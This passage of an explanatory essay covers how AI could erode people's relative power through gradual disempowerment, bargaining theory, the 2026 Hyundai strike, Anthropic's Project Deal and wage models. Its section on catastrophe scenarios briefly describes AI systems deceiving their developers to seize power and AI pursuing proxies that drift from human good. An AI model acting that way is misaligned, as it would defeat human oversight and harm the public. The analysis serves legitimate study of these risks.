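# How AI could shift relative power away from people, and how to tell

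## What does it mean for people to lose relative power?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change who has influence over whom. Firms already use AI systems to write software, sort job applications and draft contracts. As these systems take on more work, bargaining and decision-making, the people and organisations that control them may gain influence over everyone else. Some researchers think the systems themselves could come to control events. Neither change requires AI to be hostile or to malfunction, and both could happen while most people grow richer.

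### Power and two ways to lose it

Power here means the ability to shape outcomes. A group's *relative power* is that ability compared with the ability of other actors, regardless of the group's absolute wealth. Having power over an outcome is different from getting a good one. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical paper about a person who takes advice from an AI system, formally requires that a measure of power track the ability to change outcomes and not rise merely because the available outcomes are good. An adviser should score exactly zero if its messages change nothing, and as high as an agent acting directly if the person obeys it in everything.

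A tenant whose landlord happens to repair the roof every autumn has a dry house but no power over whether it gets repaired. A neighbouring tenant who can withhold rent, move out or go to court has some power over repairs, even in a year when the roof leaks.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways people can lose power. *Relative disempowerment* means losing influence compared with other actors, though people may stay as well off as before or become better off. *Absolute disempowerment* means losing the ability to secure one's own basic needs and freedoms. In the paper's milder scenario, the economy booms and people keep their purchasing power through shares, redistribution or a basic income, but they make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In the harsher scenario, people struggle to get necessities inside an economy that looks rich, for instance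 because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. The paper compares the milder scenario to the present situation of many Indigenous artists in North America, who have better tools and wider audiences than their ancestors had, while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

Workers can earn more in total while receiving a smaller share of an economy's income. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, paying 60 for work and 40 to the owners of land, buildings, machines and software. The fraction of income paid for work is called the *labour share*. Here it is 60%, around the level that Kulveit and colleagues report for the US over more than a century. If AI then raises output tenfold, to 1,000 units, and total pay for work rises by half, to 90, the labour share falls to 9%.

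New labour share = old labour share × (growth of pay ÷ growth of output) = 60% × (1.5 ÷ 10) = 9%

If the number of workers stays the same, the average worker earns 50% more than before. Meanwhile, owners' income has grown nearly 23-fold, from 40 to 910. Workers used to receive one and a half times as much as owners, and they now receive about a tenth as much. The labour share falls whenever pay grows more slowly than output, so it would still have dropped to 18% if pay had tripled.

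However, workers and owners overlap, so anyone with a pension fund receives a little of the 910. Income is also only one source of power, and a vote counts the same whether workers receive 9% of income or 60%. The fall in workers' share does matter when people compete for things whose supply cannot grow with the economy, such as land in a particular city. A 50% raise does little to help a bidder against rivals whose means have grown twenty-three-fold.

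### To a few people, or to the machines

The calculation doesn't show who directs the other 91%. There are two quite different possibilities, which discussions of AI and power often treat as one.

One is concentration, in which influence passes from most people to the few who command AI. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, an overview for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, writes that the world is already very unequal, with almost six billion people living in countries without free and fair elections. Power is still fairly spread out compared with what she fears, since by her figures no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns even 1%. It stays spread out partly because large undertakings need many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. The leaders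 of such efforts have to convince those people that the work is good, or at least acceptable. A leader with a workforce of AI systems could go ahead without persuading so many people. Such a leader would be one kind of *AI-empowered actor*, meaning a person, company, government or AI system whose influence grows because of AI capability it commands or has.

The other possibility is a handover, in which influence passes from all people, including the powerful, to AI systems. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes this happening in steps, with the AI systems following human directions throughout. A financial firm's trading systems beat human traders, politicians win elections with AI advisers, and their rivals copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price plummets, because the systems had the better strategy. Officials discover that they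 do not understand the software behind key public services well enough to change it. Signs of harm may appear only after that, as the systems keep advancing proxies (measurable stand-ins for success) that do not quite match what is good for people.

People can lose power to other people or to AI systems, and either can happen without the other. If three executives controlled AI systems that followed their instructions exactly, humans would still make all the decisions, but almost everyone would be excluded from making them. A country could instead divide AI wealth equally and keep its elections fair, while everyone from the president down approved whatever the AI systems recommended because overruling them had become too expensive. Nobody would have gained power over anyone else, but everyone would have lost control to the AI systems.

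The remedies differ as well. Breaking up a dominant AI company would spread influence among more people, but it might do nothing to prevent a handover to AI. It could even speed one up if the successor companies competed harder and delegated faster. Concentration could also come first and lead to a handover. 80,000 Hours expects some companies and governments to gain a great deal of power from AI before their own control weakens. In December 2026, the newsletter *AI #197* noted that many commentators had come out against giving the future over to AI, and that many had also realised how strong the pressure to do so would be once someone built a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human.

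### No coup, no rebellion, no malfunction

Most accounts of AI catastrophe contain a moment when something goes wrong. In a sudden takeover, AI systems with their own goals deceive their developers and then seize an advantage that nobody can contest. In a coup, people use AI to seize power. Hadshar describes an official or company that makes military AI systems secretly loyal to itself, or hacks into them, and uses them against the government. In an accident, nobody wants the result, which comes from a badly specified objective or a situation unlike anything in the system's training.

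*Gradual disempowerment* is the hypothesis that humanity could lose its influence through many small, locally sensible handovers to AI. Each step can work as intended, as when a trading system makes money or a benefits office clears its backlog, so someone looking for a breach, a crime or a bug would find none.

That makes the process hard to notice. It also makes the hypothesis hard to establish, because handing over a task is usually harmless. A person who hires an accountant has delegated something important but can still dismiss the accountant. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that for delegation to become permanent disempowerment, authority over important matters must pass to AI, people's meaningful agency must erode, and then the realistic ways of restoring it must disappear. They say each step needs its own argument, and that delegation alone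 proves little as long as people keep effective rights to decide, alternatives to the AI system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. By their definition, permanent disempowerment could happen without any acute disaster and while material prosperity continues.

The slow and sudden routes can also reinforce each other. Hadshar expects concentrated wealth to make a power grab easier, and a power grab to concentrate wealth further.

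### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues give the hypothesis its most careful form. They use the word "alignment", which AI researchers normally apply to AI systems, for the degree to which any system satisfies what humans want, and they ask it of economies, cultures and states. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. The large systems that people live in, such as economies and governments, broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
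2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate human action, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both of those supports weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse.
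6. If enough of them drift far enough, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. People have *explicit influence* when they deliberately steer institutions, such as by voting, striking, boycotting or suing. They have *implicit influence* because institutions need their work, taxes, service or consent. Civics lessons cover explicit influence, but Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence may matter more.

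Their most everyday example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas, mostly acting in their own interests, reliably supply coffee to people in rich countries. They serve these customers because the customers have money to spend, which they have mainly because somebody needs their work. States also depend on people. A government that wants a productive workforce and a motivated army has a reason to pay for schools. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the regime. Culture has a cruder check, which is that beliefs and practices that ruin the communities holding them have tended to disappear along with those communities.

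Explicit influence depends on implicit influence more than it appears to. A strike hurts an employer who cannot replace the strikers, and a boycott hurts a seller who needs the customers' money. If AI systems can do the strikers' jobs, workers may keep the legal right to strike but achieve very little by using it.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that implicit influence is hard to see because nobody has ever lived without it. The claim that this influence depends on being needed is hard to test for the same reason, since no country has yet run without needing its people. States that live off oil are the closest comparison, but an imperfect one. Governments pay pensions to people whose work they no longer need, which seems to count against the claim, though pensioners vote. Nor has being needed ever been enough to secure decent treatment, since slaveholders needed the people they enslaved. Being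 needed helps people only if they are able to withhold what others need from them.

Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this. Property seizures, revoked rights and genocide all happened in societies that depended on human labour. They reply that this dependence still limited how badly people could be treated, because systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed, and that automation could remove this limit. This claim is weaker than "institutions serve people because they need them", and easier to defend.

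The sixth and last claim is much more speculative than the ones before it, and relative disempowerment does not depend on it. Someone can believe that automation weakens people's hold on institutions and still doubt that this ends in extinction or anything close to it. 80,000 Hours takes the hypothesis seriously but says it is very uncertain about how likely the various scenarios are. It also lists the counterargument that advanced AI may help people deal with the problem as it arises.

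Kulveit and colleagues trace the idea back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 catalogue of existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) included a slow one, in which evolutionary competition gradually erodes human potential or core values. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning would make society better at getting whatever it can measure, and that this could become a slow catastrophe. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell focused on competitive pressure, describing automated companies that prefer to deal with one another. A year later Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished "decisive" AI catastrophes from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken society until some trigger makes it collapse. Christiano's and Kasirzadeh's accounts both still involved a breakdown, which Kulveit and colleagues' account does not require.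 Kulveit and colleagues also applied the argument to the economy, culture and the state together, where earlier writers had mostly considered one system at a time.

### What AI systems can do on their own at the end of 2026

How soon any of this matters depends partly on how much work AI can do unaided. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had an 80% time horizon of about four hours, according to the November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty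 and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving fast on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

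The length of these time horizons is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that systematic error in the human timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the rate of doubling barely changed. AI agents also manage less in real workplaces than on test suites. By the same November essay's calculation, they manage tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and sixteen inside OpenAI at 80% reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

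AI systems at the end of 2026 are improving quickly, but their abilities are uneven, and they cannot simply take over most people's jobs. People could still begin to lose influence before AI can do that. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will face competition from teams of humans and AI before they face it from AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, and their work reflects human values less well than people's unaided work did, important work will start to drift away from those values while people are still doing it.

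## How does AI change who gets the better bargain?

Kulveit and colleagues trace much of people's influence to the fact that institutions need them. The sociologist Emerson proposed a precise version of this idea in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. He defines A's power as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. B's dependence increases with how much B wants something A can provide, and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account what B would lose by switching. An employee with good offers from other firms nearby therefore depends little on her current employer, which has little power over her.

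On this view, power is always power over someone in particular. A carmaker may dictate prices to a small parts supplier but give in to its own factory union. Two parties also usually depend on each other, so Emerson defines A's power advantage over B as A's power over B minus B's power over A. If two business partners would each go bankrupt without the other, neither has an advantage, though each has a great deal of power over the other.

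Emerson illustrates the theory with two children who have only each other to play with. They take turns, and neither dominates. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know only the first. Because the first child now has another playmate, Emerson predicts that the second will slowly start agreeing to things he used to refuse. He is no worse a playmate than before, and none of the three needs to understand what has happened. An employer that acquires an AI system able to do some of its employees' work is in the same position as the first child.

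The theory also distinguishes a job's importance from the power it brings. Emerson asks whether baseball teams prize pitchers above centre fielders because pitchers matter more or because good ones are harder to find, and he thinks scarcity has shaped such rankings the most. A hospital needs accurate translation as much as ever, but translators lose power over the hospital once software translates well enough.

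Emerson cites two supporting experiments in which people conformed more to a group when they cared more about what it offered, and less when other groups would accept them. He deliberately did not specify how wanting something and having alternatives combine, so his theory gives the direction of a change in power but not its size.

### A formula for splitting the gains

Economists get amounts from a rule that goes back to the mathematician John Nash. In 1950 he considered two parties who can create something of value if they agree on how to divide it. Each has a *fallback*, which is what it gets if they make no deal. Nash listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet:

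- It wastes nothing.
- It treats two parties in identical positions identically.
- It does not depend on the units in which each side measures its satisfaction.
- It stays the same if someone removes options that the parties would not have chosen anyway.

He proved that only one settlement meets all of them, the one that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks.

Real parties are rarely equally good at bargaining, so later economists dropped the condition of identical treatment and gave each side a *bargaining weight*. This is the fraction of the gains from a deal that a party's bargaining skill and position secure for it. For a worker and a firm dividing a sum of money, the settlement maximises

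(pay − worker's fallback)^weight × (total − pay − firm's fallback)^(1 − weight)

and the solution is

pay = worker's fallback + weight × (total − worker's fallback − firm's fallback)

The total is what the worker and the firm produce together. The worker's fallback is what she could get without this job, from another employer, self-employment or benefits. The firm's fallback is what it could earn without her, after paying for any replacement, such as another worker or a machine. The bracket holds the gains from the deal, the money that exists only if the two agree. The worker's weight runs from 0 to 1 and rises if she is more patient than the firm, better informed or able to make the last offer.

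Suppose the total is 100, the worker's fallback is 20, the firm's is 10 and the weight is 0.5. The gains from the deal are 70, the total minus both fallbacks. The worker gets her 20 plus half of the 70, which makes 55, and the firm gets the other 45. AI can change the total, either fallback or the weight.

| What changes | Total | Worker's fallback | Firm's fallback | Weight | Pay | Worker's share |
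|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting case) | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 55 | 55% |
| AI can do much of the job without her | 100 | 20 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | 30% |
| AI raises output with her and without her | 300 | 20 | 200 | 0.5 | 60 | 20% |
| The firm negotiates better | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.3 | 41 | 41% |
| AI lets her earn more on her own | 100 | 50 | 10 | 0.5 | 70 | 70% |
| AI raises output only if she is there | 300 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 155 | 52% |

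When AI raises the firm's fallback to 60, the worker loses 25, although she keeps her job and produces exactly what she did before. This happens even though the firm would still earn 40 less with the AI system than with her, because the system reduces how much the firm would lose if she left.

When the total rises to 300 and the firm's fallback rises to 200, her pay goes up from 55 to 60, but the firm's income goes up from 45 to 240. Her share drops from 55% to 20%, which is relative disempowerment within a single job.

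Whether her pay rises depends on the gap between the total and the firm's fallback. This gap is what the firm would lose if she left, so it is the closest thing in the formula to Emerson's dependence. In the starting case the gap is 90. AI that can do much of the job without her cuts it to 40. When AI raises the total by 200 and the firm's fallback by 190, the gap grows only to 100, so her pay rises by 5. If the firm could get none of the extra 200 without her, her pay would rise by 100, to 155.

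AI strengthens workers whenever it helps them more than it improves their employers' alternatives. A designer who once needed an agency to find clients, write contracts and send invoices might do all of that with AI and set up alone. In the table, that raises her fallback to 50 and her pay to 70, even if she never leaves. AI could also raise her weight by helping her find out what similar firms pay or rehearse the negotiation. If only her weight changed, to 0.7, she would get 69.

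Her fallback is usually a job somewhere else, though, and other employers can buy the same AI, so that fallback can get worse too. If the firm's fallback is 60 and hers falls from 20 to 10, her pay drops again, from 30 to 25. The effect across a whole economy depends on what new work appears, which a formula for one bargain doesn't include.

The formula also shows how an AI company could profit without its product doing any work. A firm whose fallback rises from 10 to 60 gains the 25 that the worker loses. It would therefore pay up to 25 just for access to the AI system, as a credible threat. If only one company sells such a system, most of the worker's lost pay could go to that company.

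Some economists object that a threat to walk away matters only if the party making it would be better off leaving. In the starting case, the firm gets 45 and the worker gets 55. If AI could earn the firm only 40 without her, replacing her would cost it 5, so she can ignore the threat and her pay stays at 55. If AI could earn the firm 60, she would have to leave it at least that much to keep her job, and her pay would fall to 40. In this view, the original 20 and 10 are what each side gets while a dispute lasts, and replacement is a separate option.

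Under both accounts, a good enough replacement lowers pay, but the timing differs. Under Nash's rule, pay falls a little with each improvement in AI. In the alternative, pay holds steady until AI passes a threshold, after which every further gain for the firm comes out of the worker's pay. If the alternative is right, we can learn little from steady wages about how close workers are to losing their bargaining position.

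### The Hyundai strike of 2026

Neither version explains why strikes happen, because both assume that the two sides know each other's position and settle at once. A real dispute, such as the one at Hyundai Motor in South Korea in 2026, shows what each side can hold out for. Replacement by AI was an explicit issue in that dispute.

In January, Hyundai presented a redesigned Atlas, the humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, and announced plans to put the robots on production lines. Hyundai's union, which has about 40,000 members, then added a demand for "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" to the yearly pay talks (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). More than 86% of members voted in favour of a strike. Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, describes the demand as a veto over the robots.

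Atlas could not have replaced the strikers. According to Carscoops' *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs* (2026), the robots are due to start work in 2028 at a plant in the US state of Georgia, where they will do the simple task of putting parts in order for the line. Hyundai expects them to assemble components by 2030. The company had set no date for using them in Korea, and the union's negotiator said workers had to prepare and make sure there were safeguards, according to The Wall Street Journal, as cited in CzechCrunch's *Dělníci vs. stroje*. Hyundai's fallback was therefore still poor, but both sides expected it to improve.

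The strikes lasted 60 hours in total and included the first full-day strike in a decade, on 21 August. Because Hyundai runs two shifts, its lines stopped for 120 hours. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor wage talks end in tentative deal* gives an industry estimate of 55,200 cars not built and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in lost sales. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) puts the loss at only "more than 1 trillion won". Both figures overstate the harm to the company, since lost sales are not lost profit and a carmaker can catch up on some of its orders.

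The workers won a base pay raise of 100,000 won a month (about $72), or 4.1%. Each also received 15 shares and a bonus of four months' base pay plus 12.7 million won. The union valued the package at 40.84 million won per member, close to $30,000. Williams (2026) reports in *Hyundai strike* that management had earlier offered 89,000 won a month and that the union wanted 149,600. If those figures are right, the strike closed less than a fifth of the gap on base pay, though the bonus also improved.

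The workers got much less on robots. Hyundai agreed to hire 500 production and technical workers by 2028, share its progress on new technology openly, and work with the union on responding to the changes. The job security clause only commits the two sides to discuss employment when Hyundai introduces new businesses, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026). It doesn't guarantee anyone's job or give the union a veto. The union also agreed that Hyundai needs robotics and "physical AI" (AI that controls machines) to stay competitive.

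Members approved the deal on 31 August with 61.5% of the votes cast, on a turnout of 78.6%, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal* reports. About 48% of all members therefore voted for the deal, compared with the 86% who had voted to strike.

This fits what the bargaining rule predicts for workers who are still hard to replace. They won concessions on pay, but could not use their bargaining power to protect themselves for the years when they may no longer have it. Hyundai can renegotiate pay every year, and it kept control of the robots, which would strengthen its position in every later negotiation.

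Other explanations fit too. The Korean chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix had just paid record bonuses, which raised expectations at Hyundai. Hyundai also had reasons to automate that were unrelated to the union, since US tariffs had cut its operating profit by 30.8% in the first quarter and Chinese rivals were growing fast. South Korea's president had called the arrival of humanoid robots unavoidable. The union may have cared more about the bonus than about a robot due in another country in two years.

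The dispute also cannot show that a better fallback lowers pay, because Hyundai did not have one yet. Testing that would require comparing settlements before and after the robots can do the work, or at similar plants with and without them. CzechCrunch cites the Oxford University economist Carl Benedikt Frey, who thinks Hyundai will be the first place to show how far workers can defend themselves against humanoid robots.

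What makes the robots a threat to a union in particular is clear from Emerson's theory. He lists four ways in which a weaker party can reduce its disadvantage:

1. It can want less of what the other side offers.
2. It can find other sources.
3. It can make itself more valued, for instance by giving the other side status.
4. It can join with others, so that the stronger party has nobody else to turn to.

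Emerson gives organised labour as an example of the fourth. Robots, which will never join the union, would give Hyundai an alternative to its 40,000 union members. The company plans to introduce them first at a non-union plant in Georgia.

Winning higher pay may even speed this up, because a robot pays for itself sooner when it replaces a more expensive worker. A South Korean state research institute estimates that an Atlas robot will cost about $130,000 and pay for itself in roughly two years, which implies savings of about $65,000 a year.

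American film actors seem to have done better on the same issue. In May 2026, three years after a strike partly about AI, their union reached a deal with the studios. The union's chief negotiator said in The Brussels Times' *Hollywood studios and actors find common ground on AI* that the studios had accepted that people should keep doing most creative work, but that members still had serious concerns. If his account of the deal is accurate, one possible reason is that audiences pay to see particular people, so a studio that replaces a famous actor loses part of what it sells. Few drivers know or care who assembled their car.

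### When one side has the better negotiator

Bargaining power is hard to observe. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes close to measuring it by randomly assigning people stronger or weaker AI negotiators and comparing the prices they got.

In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office who wanted to buy and sell personal belongings. Each had a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for under ten minutes about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy, their prices and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each person's agent then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in an office messaging channel. Nobody could step in or approve a deal once trading began.

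Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a fifty-fifty chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants learned about this difference, and which run counted, only after filling in a survey about all four. The run that counted was one of the two that used only Opus. Its agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then handed over the goods.

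The stronger model, Opus, did better than Haiku on most measures. In runs that mixed the two, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Chance alone would produce gaps that large about 3% of the time for sellers and 1.5% for buyers. Each advantage was about an eighth of the average price across all runs, which was $20.05. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

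When both sides have Opus, the two advantages almost cancel out, and the price is about 23 cents higher than when both have Haiku. When only one side has Opus, the price differs by $5.13 depending on whether that side is the buyer or the seller. A better negotiator is therefore useful mainly because the other party lacks one. Anthropic also reports a larger gap, with an average price of $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus, but those averages cover different items, so they combine the effects of better bargaining and more valuable goods.

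These prices imply a rough bargaining weight. Suppose a seller would accept $10 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $30. With equal weights, they settle at $20. If the seller gets an extra $2.68, she captures $12.68 of the $20 at stake, which raises her weight from 0.5 to about 0.63.

However, part of the effect may come from differences in fallbacks. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid against one another. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. A seller with several bidders has a better fallback, whoever negotiates. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have found better opportunities, which would make its effect on prices look larger than it was.

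People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. In the survey, people rated the fairness of each deal on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides and each end meant unfair to one of them. Deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06, and deals made by Opus averaged 4.05. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference could easily be chance. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

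This is weaker evidence than it seems that people didn't notice their worse deals. If one end of the scale means a deal favored the buyer and the other means it favored the seller, unfair deals for people with Haiku would fall toward one end when they bought and the other when they sold. These would cancel out, and the average would still be about 4. The comparison of runs also included only 28 people. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the usual statistical test to detect a preference, and 17 (61%) did. Some people may have noticed, but the study was too small to tell.

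Most people may well not notice when their agent gets them a worse deal. A person who sells a bike for $38 sees only that price and cannot know that another agent would have got $65. An employee likewise may not know that their raise could have been larger. In Emerson's example of two children, one could start giving way to the other without either understanding how their friendship had changed, and people who leave their bargaining to agents see even less of what happened.

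Participants' instructions to their agents made no measurable difference. Some told their agents to start low and push hard, and others asked them to be nice to colleagues. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more, but almost all of that came from asking prices that were about $26 higher to begin with. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid no less. If this holds elsewhere, someone with a weak agent could not make up for it by telling it to be tough.

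The experiment has several limits. The participants volunteered, worked for the company that made the models and were trading with colleagues they would see the next day. The sums were small, and the $100 came from Anthropic. The study found a gap between two Claude models but did not measure how large it would be between rival companies' products. Nobody negotiated in person for comparison, so even people with Haiku might have done better than they would have on their own.

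The agents also made mistakes that a person would have caught. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another claimed to have just moved house. In a hostile market, others could exploit errors like these. Anthropic warns that someone could trick an agent into revealing private information. If an agent revealed the lowest price its owner would accept, a buyer could offer that price and take all the gains from the deal.

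Anthropic notes that its main result is similar to what Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 about how a model's size affects its negotiating. Anthropic's finding on instructions is less secure, because Imas, Lee and Misra, also in 2025, found that agents' results did vary with how people prompted them and with those people's demographic characteristics. Differences between people could therefore carry over into AI bargaining even if everyone had the same model. Anthropic says that recent economics experiments of this kind mostly used imaginary goods or artificial databases. Its own study used real goods but had only 69 people, so the size of the advantage in a salary negotiation, for example, is still unknown.

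### Who has the strongest AI

Project Deal assigned the better model at random. Elsewhere, who gets a better model depends on what people can pay and what AI developers choose to release.

Developers always have their newest models first. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. For those seven months, only its staff and selected partners and testers could use it. Developers also hold models back for safety reasons. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. Such caution may well be justified, but it gives the developer, and anyone it grants access, a tool that the people they bargain with cannot get.

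Those who bargain often have more reason to pay for a stronger model. Going by Anthropic's average, someone who sells a single used bike would gain $2.68 from using one, and may not think it worth paying for. A company that makes 100,000 similar deals a year would gain $268,000. Employers, landlords and insurers negotiate the same kind of contract repeatedly, while the people they negotiate with do so only a few times in their lives. A company also learns from every deal what people in a given position tend to accept.

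But leads in AI have often been short. OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, about four months before the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. R1 had reported results close to o1's, and anyone could download and run it. In March 2023, OpenAI charged $30 to process a million tokens (word fragments) of input with GPT-4. Sixteen months later it charged 15 cents for GPT-4o mini, which scored nearly as well on a standard exam-style test. Opus 4.5, the stronger model in Project Deal, was no longer Anthropic's best when the company published the results four months after the trading.

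Having a better model a few months before the other side matters more when the deal lasts longer. In a market for second-hand goods, the other side soon catches up and the next sale is fair again, but a ten-year lease or supply contract keeps its terms long after both parties have the same model.

Cheap, widely available AI can make bargaining weights more equal, and it limits what AI companies can charge. If ten companies sell a system that raises the firm's fallback from 10 to 60, none of them can charge 25 for it, and the firm keeps nearly all of that 25. The worker gets 30 either way. She could get back to 55 only if she could earn that much on her own, and then she would have no reason to stay.

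## What happens to people's income and ownership as AI does more of the work?

Across an economy, workers' fallback options depend on how much work AI leaves for people. Economists study this by treating work as a large collection of small tasks, some easier to automate than others. A bookkeeper, for example, reads receipts, matches them to payments, notices any that look odd and phones the client about them. Software may take over the matching years before it can handle the phone calls.

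### Why wages can rise before they fall

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, built a model of this kind to study the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to perform every task that humans can. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine would need to do them. Walking over rough ground takes far more than adding up a spreadsheet, although most people find it easier. Machines can do every task up to some level of computing power, and people must do the rest. That level rises as technology improves.

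The model assumes that tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one holds back everything else. It also assumes competitive markets, in which workers earn what an extra hour of work adds to output and owners earn what an extra machine adds.

Automation pushes wages both up and down. It pushes them up when machines take over tasks that a limited number of workers used to do, because output rises and the tasks that still need people become more valuable. If software drafts ten times as many building plans, engineers who can approve them will be in short supply. Automation also pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Once enough of the people who used to draft plans have retrained to approve them, one more approver adds little.

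Korinek and Suh's formulas show how these effects play out. Take an economy with one unit of labour and ten units of machinery, and the degree of complementarity that they use in their simulations. If *a* is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, then

output = 1 ÷ (a² ÷ 10 + (1 − a)²)

total wages = (1 − a)² × output²

These hold until machines can do about 91% of tasks. After that, further automation has no effect, because people already work alongside machines on tasks that either could do.

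| Tasks machines can do | Output | Total wages | Owners' income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 9.8 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 9% |

Wages more than quadruple by the time machines can do 70% of tasks, then fall by nearly four-fifths. Output never falls, but the labour share of income falls throughout, even during the long period when wages are rising.

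Wages can also drop suddenly. When Korinek and Suh assume tasks are even harder to substitute for one another, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon fall by about 85%.

### A race between automation and investment

The table keeps the amount of machinery fixed at ten units. In practice, high returns would lead owners to build more machines, which would make the remaining human work scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, each starting from a labour share of 66%.

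| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Some tasks always stay out of reach, and machines take over 1% of the remaining ones each year | They grow with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | They grow slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
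| Bout of automation | AI takes over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse early and start recovering around year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, output ends up growing 18% a year while wages stand still.

In Korinek and Suh's model, fast enough automation can make wages collapse even if there are always some tasks that only people can do. As long as machines take over less than 9% of the remaining tasks each year, wages eventually grow at twice the rate of automation. Between 9% and 18%, faster automation slows wage growth because investment cannot keep pace. Above 18%, wages collapse and labour's share of income goes to zero. These thresholds are not forecasts, because they depend on parameter values that Korinek and Suh chose for illustration.

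Even in the mildest scenario, business as usual, wages peak after about ten years if the model includes a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income. After 25 years, labour is no longer scarce. But wages can keep growing, even when machines could do everything, if people insist on humans for enough jobs, such as priests and judges. In a version of the model where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of stars earns more and more while most people's labour loses much of its value.

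Many economists would object that technology has always created new jobs. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, and reading and judging the result, all of which people did long before AI. A machine that can do every small task can do any new job made out of them, but only if a job is no more than the sum of its tasks. That is doubtful for work that depends on trust or on knowing a particular client for twenty years.

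### Models in which wages hold up

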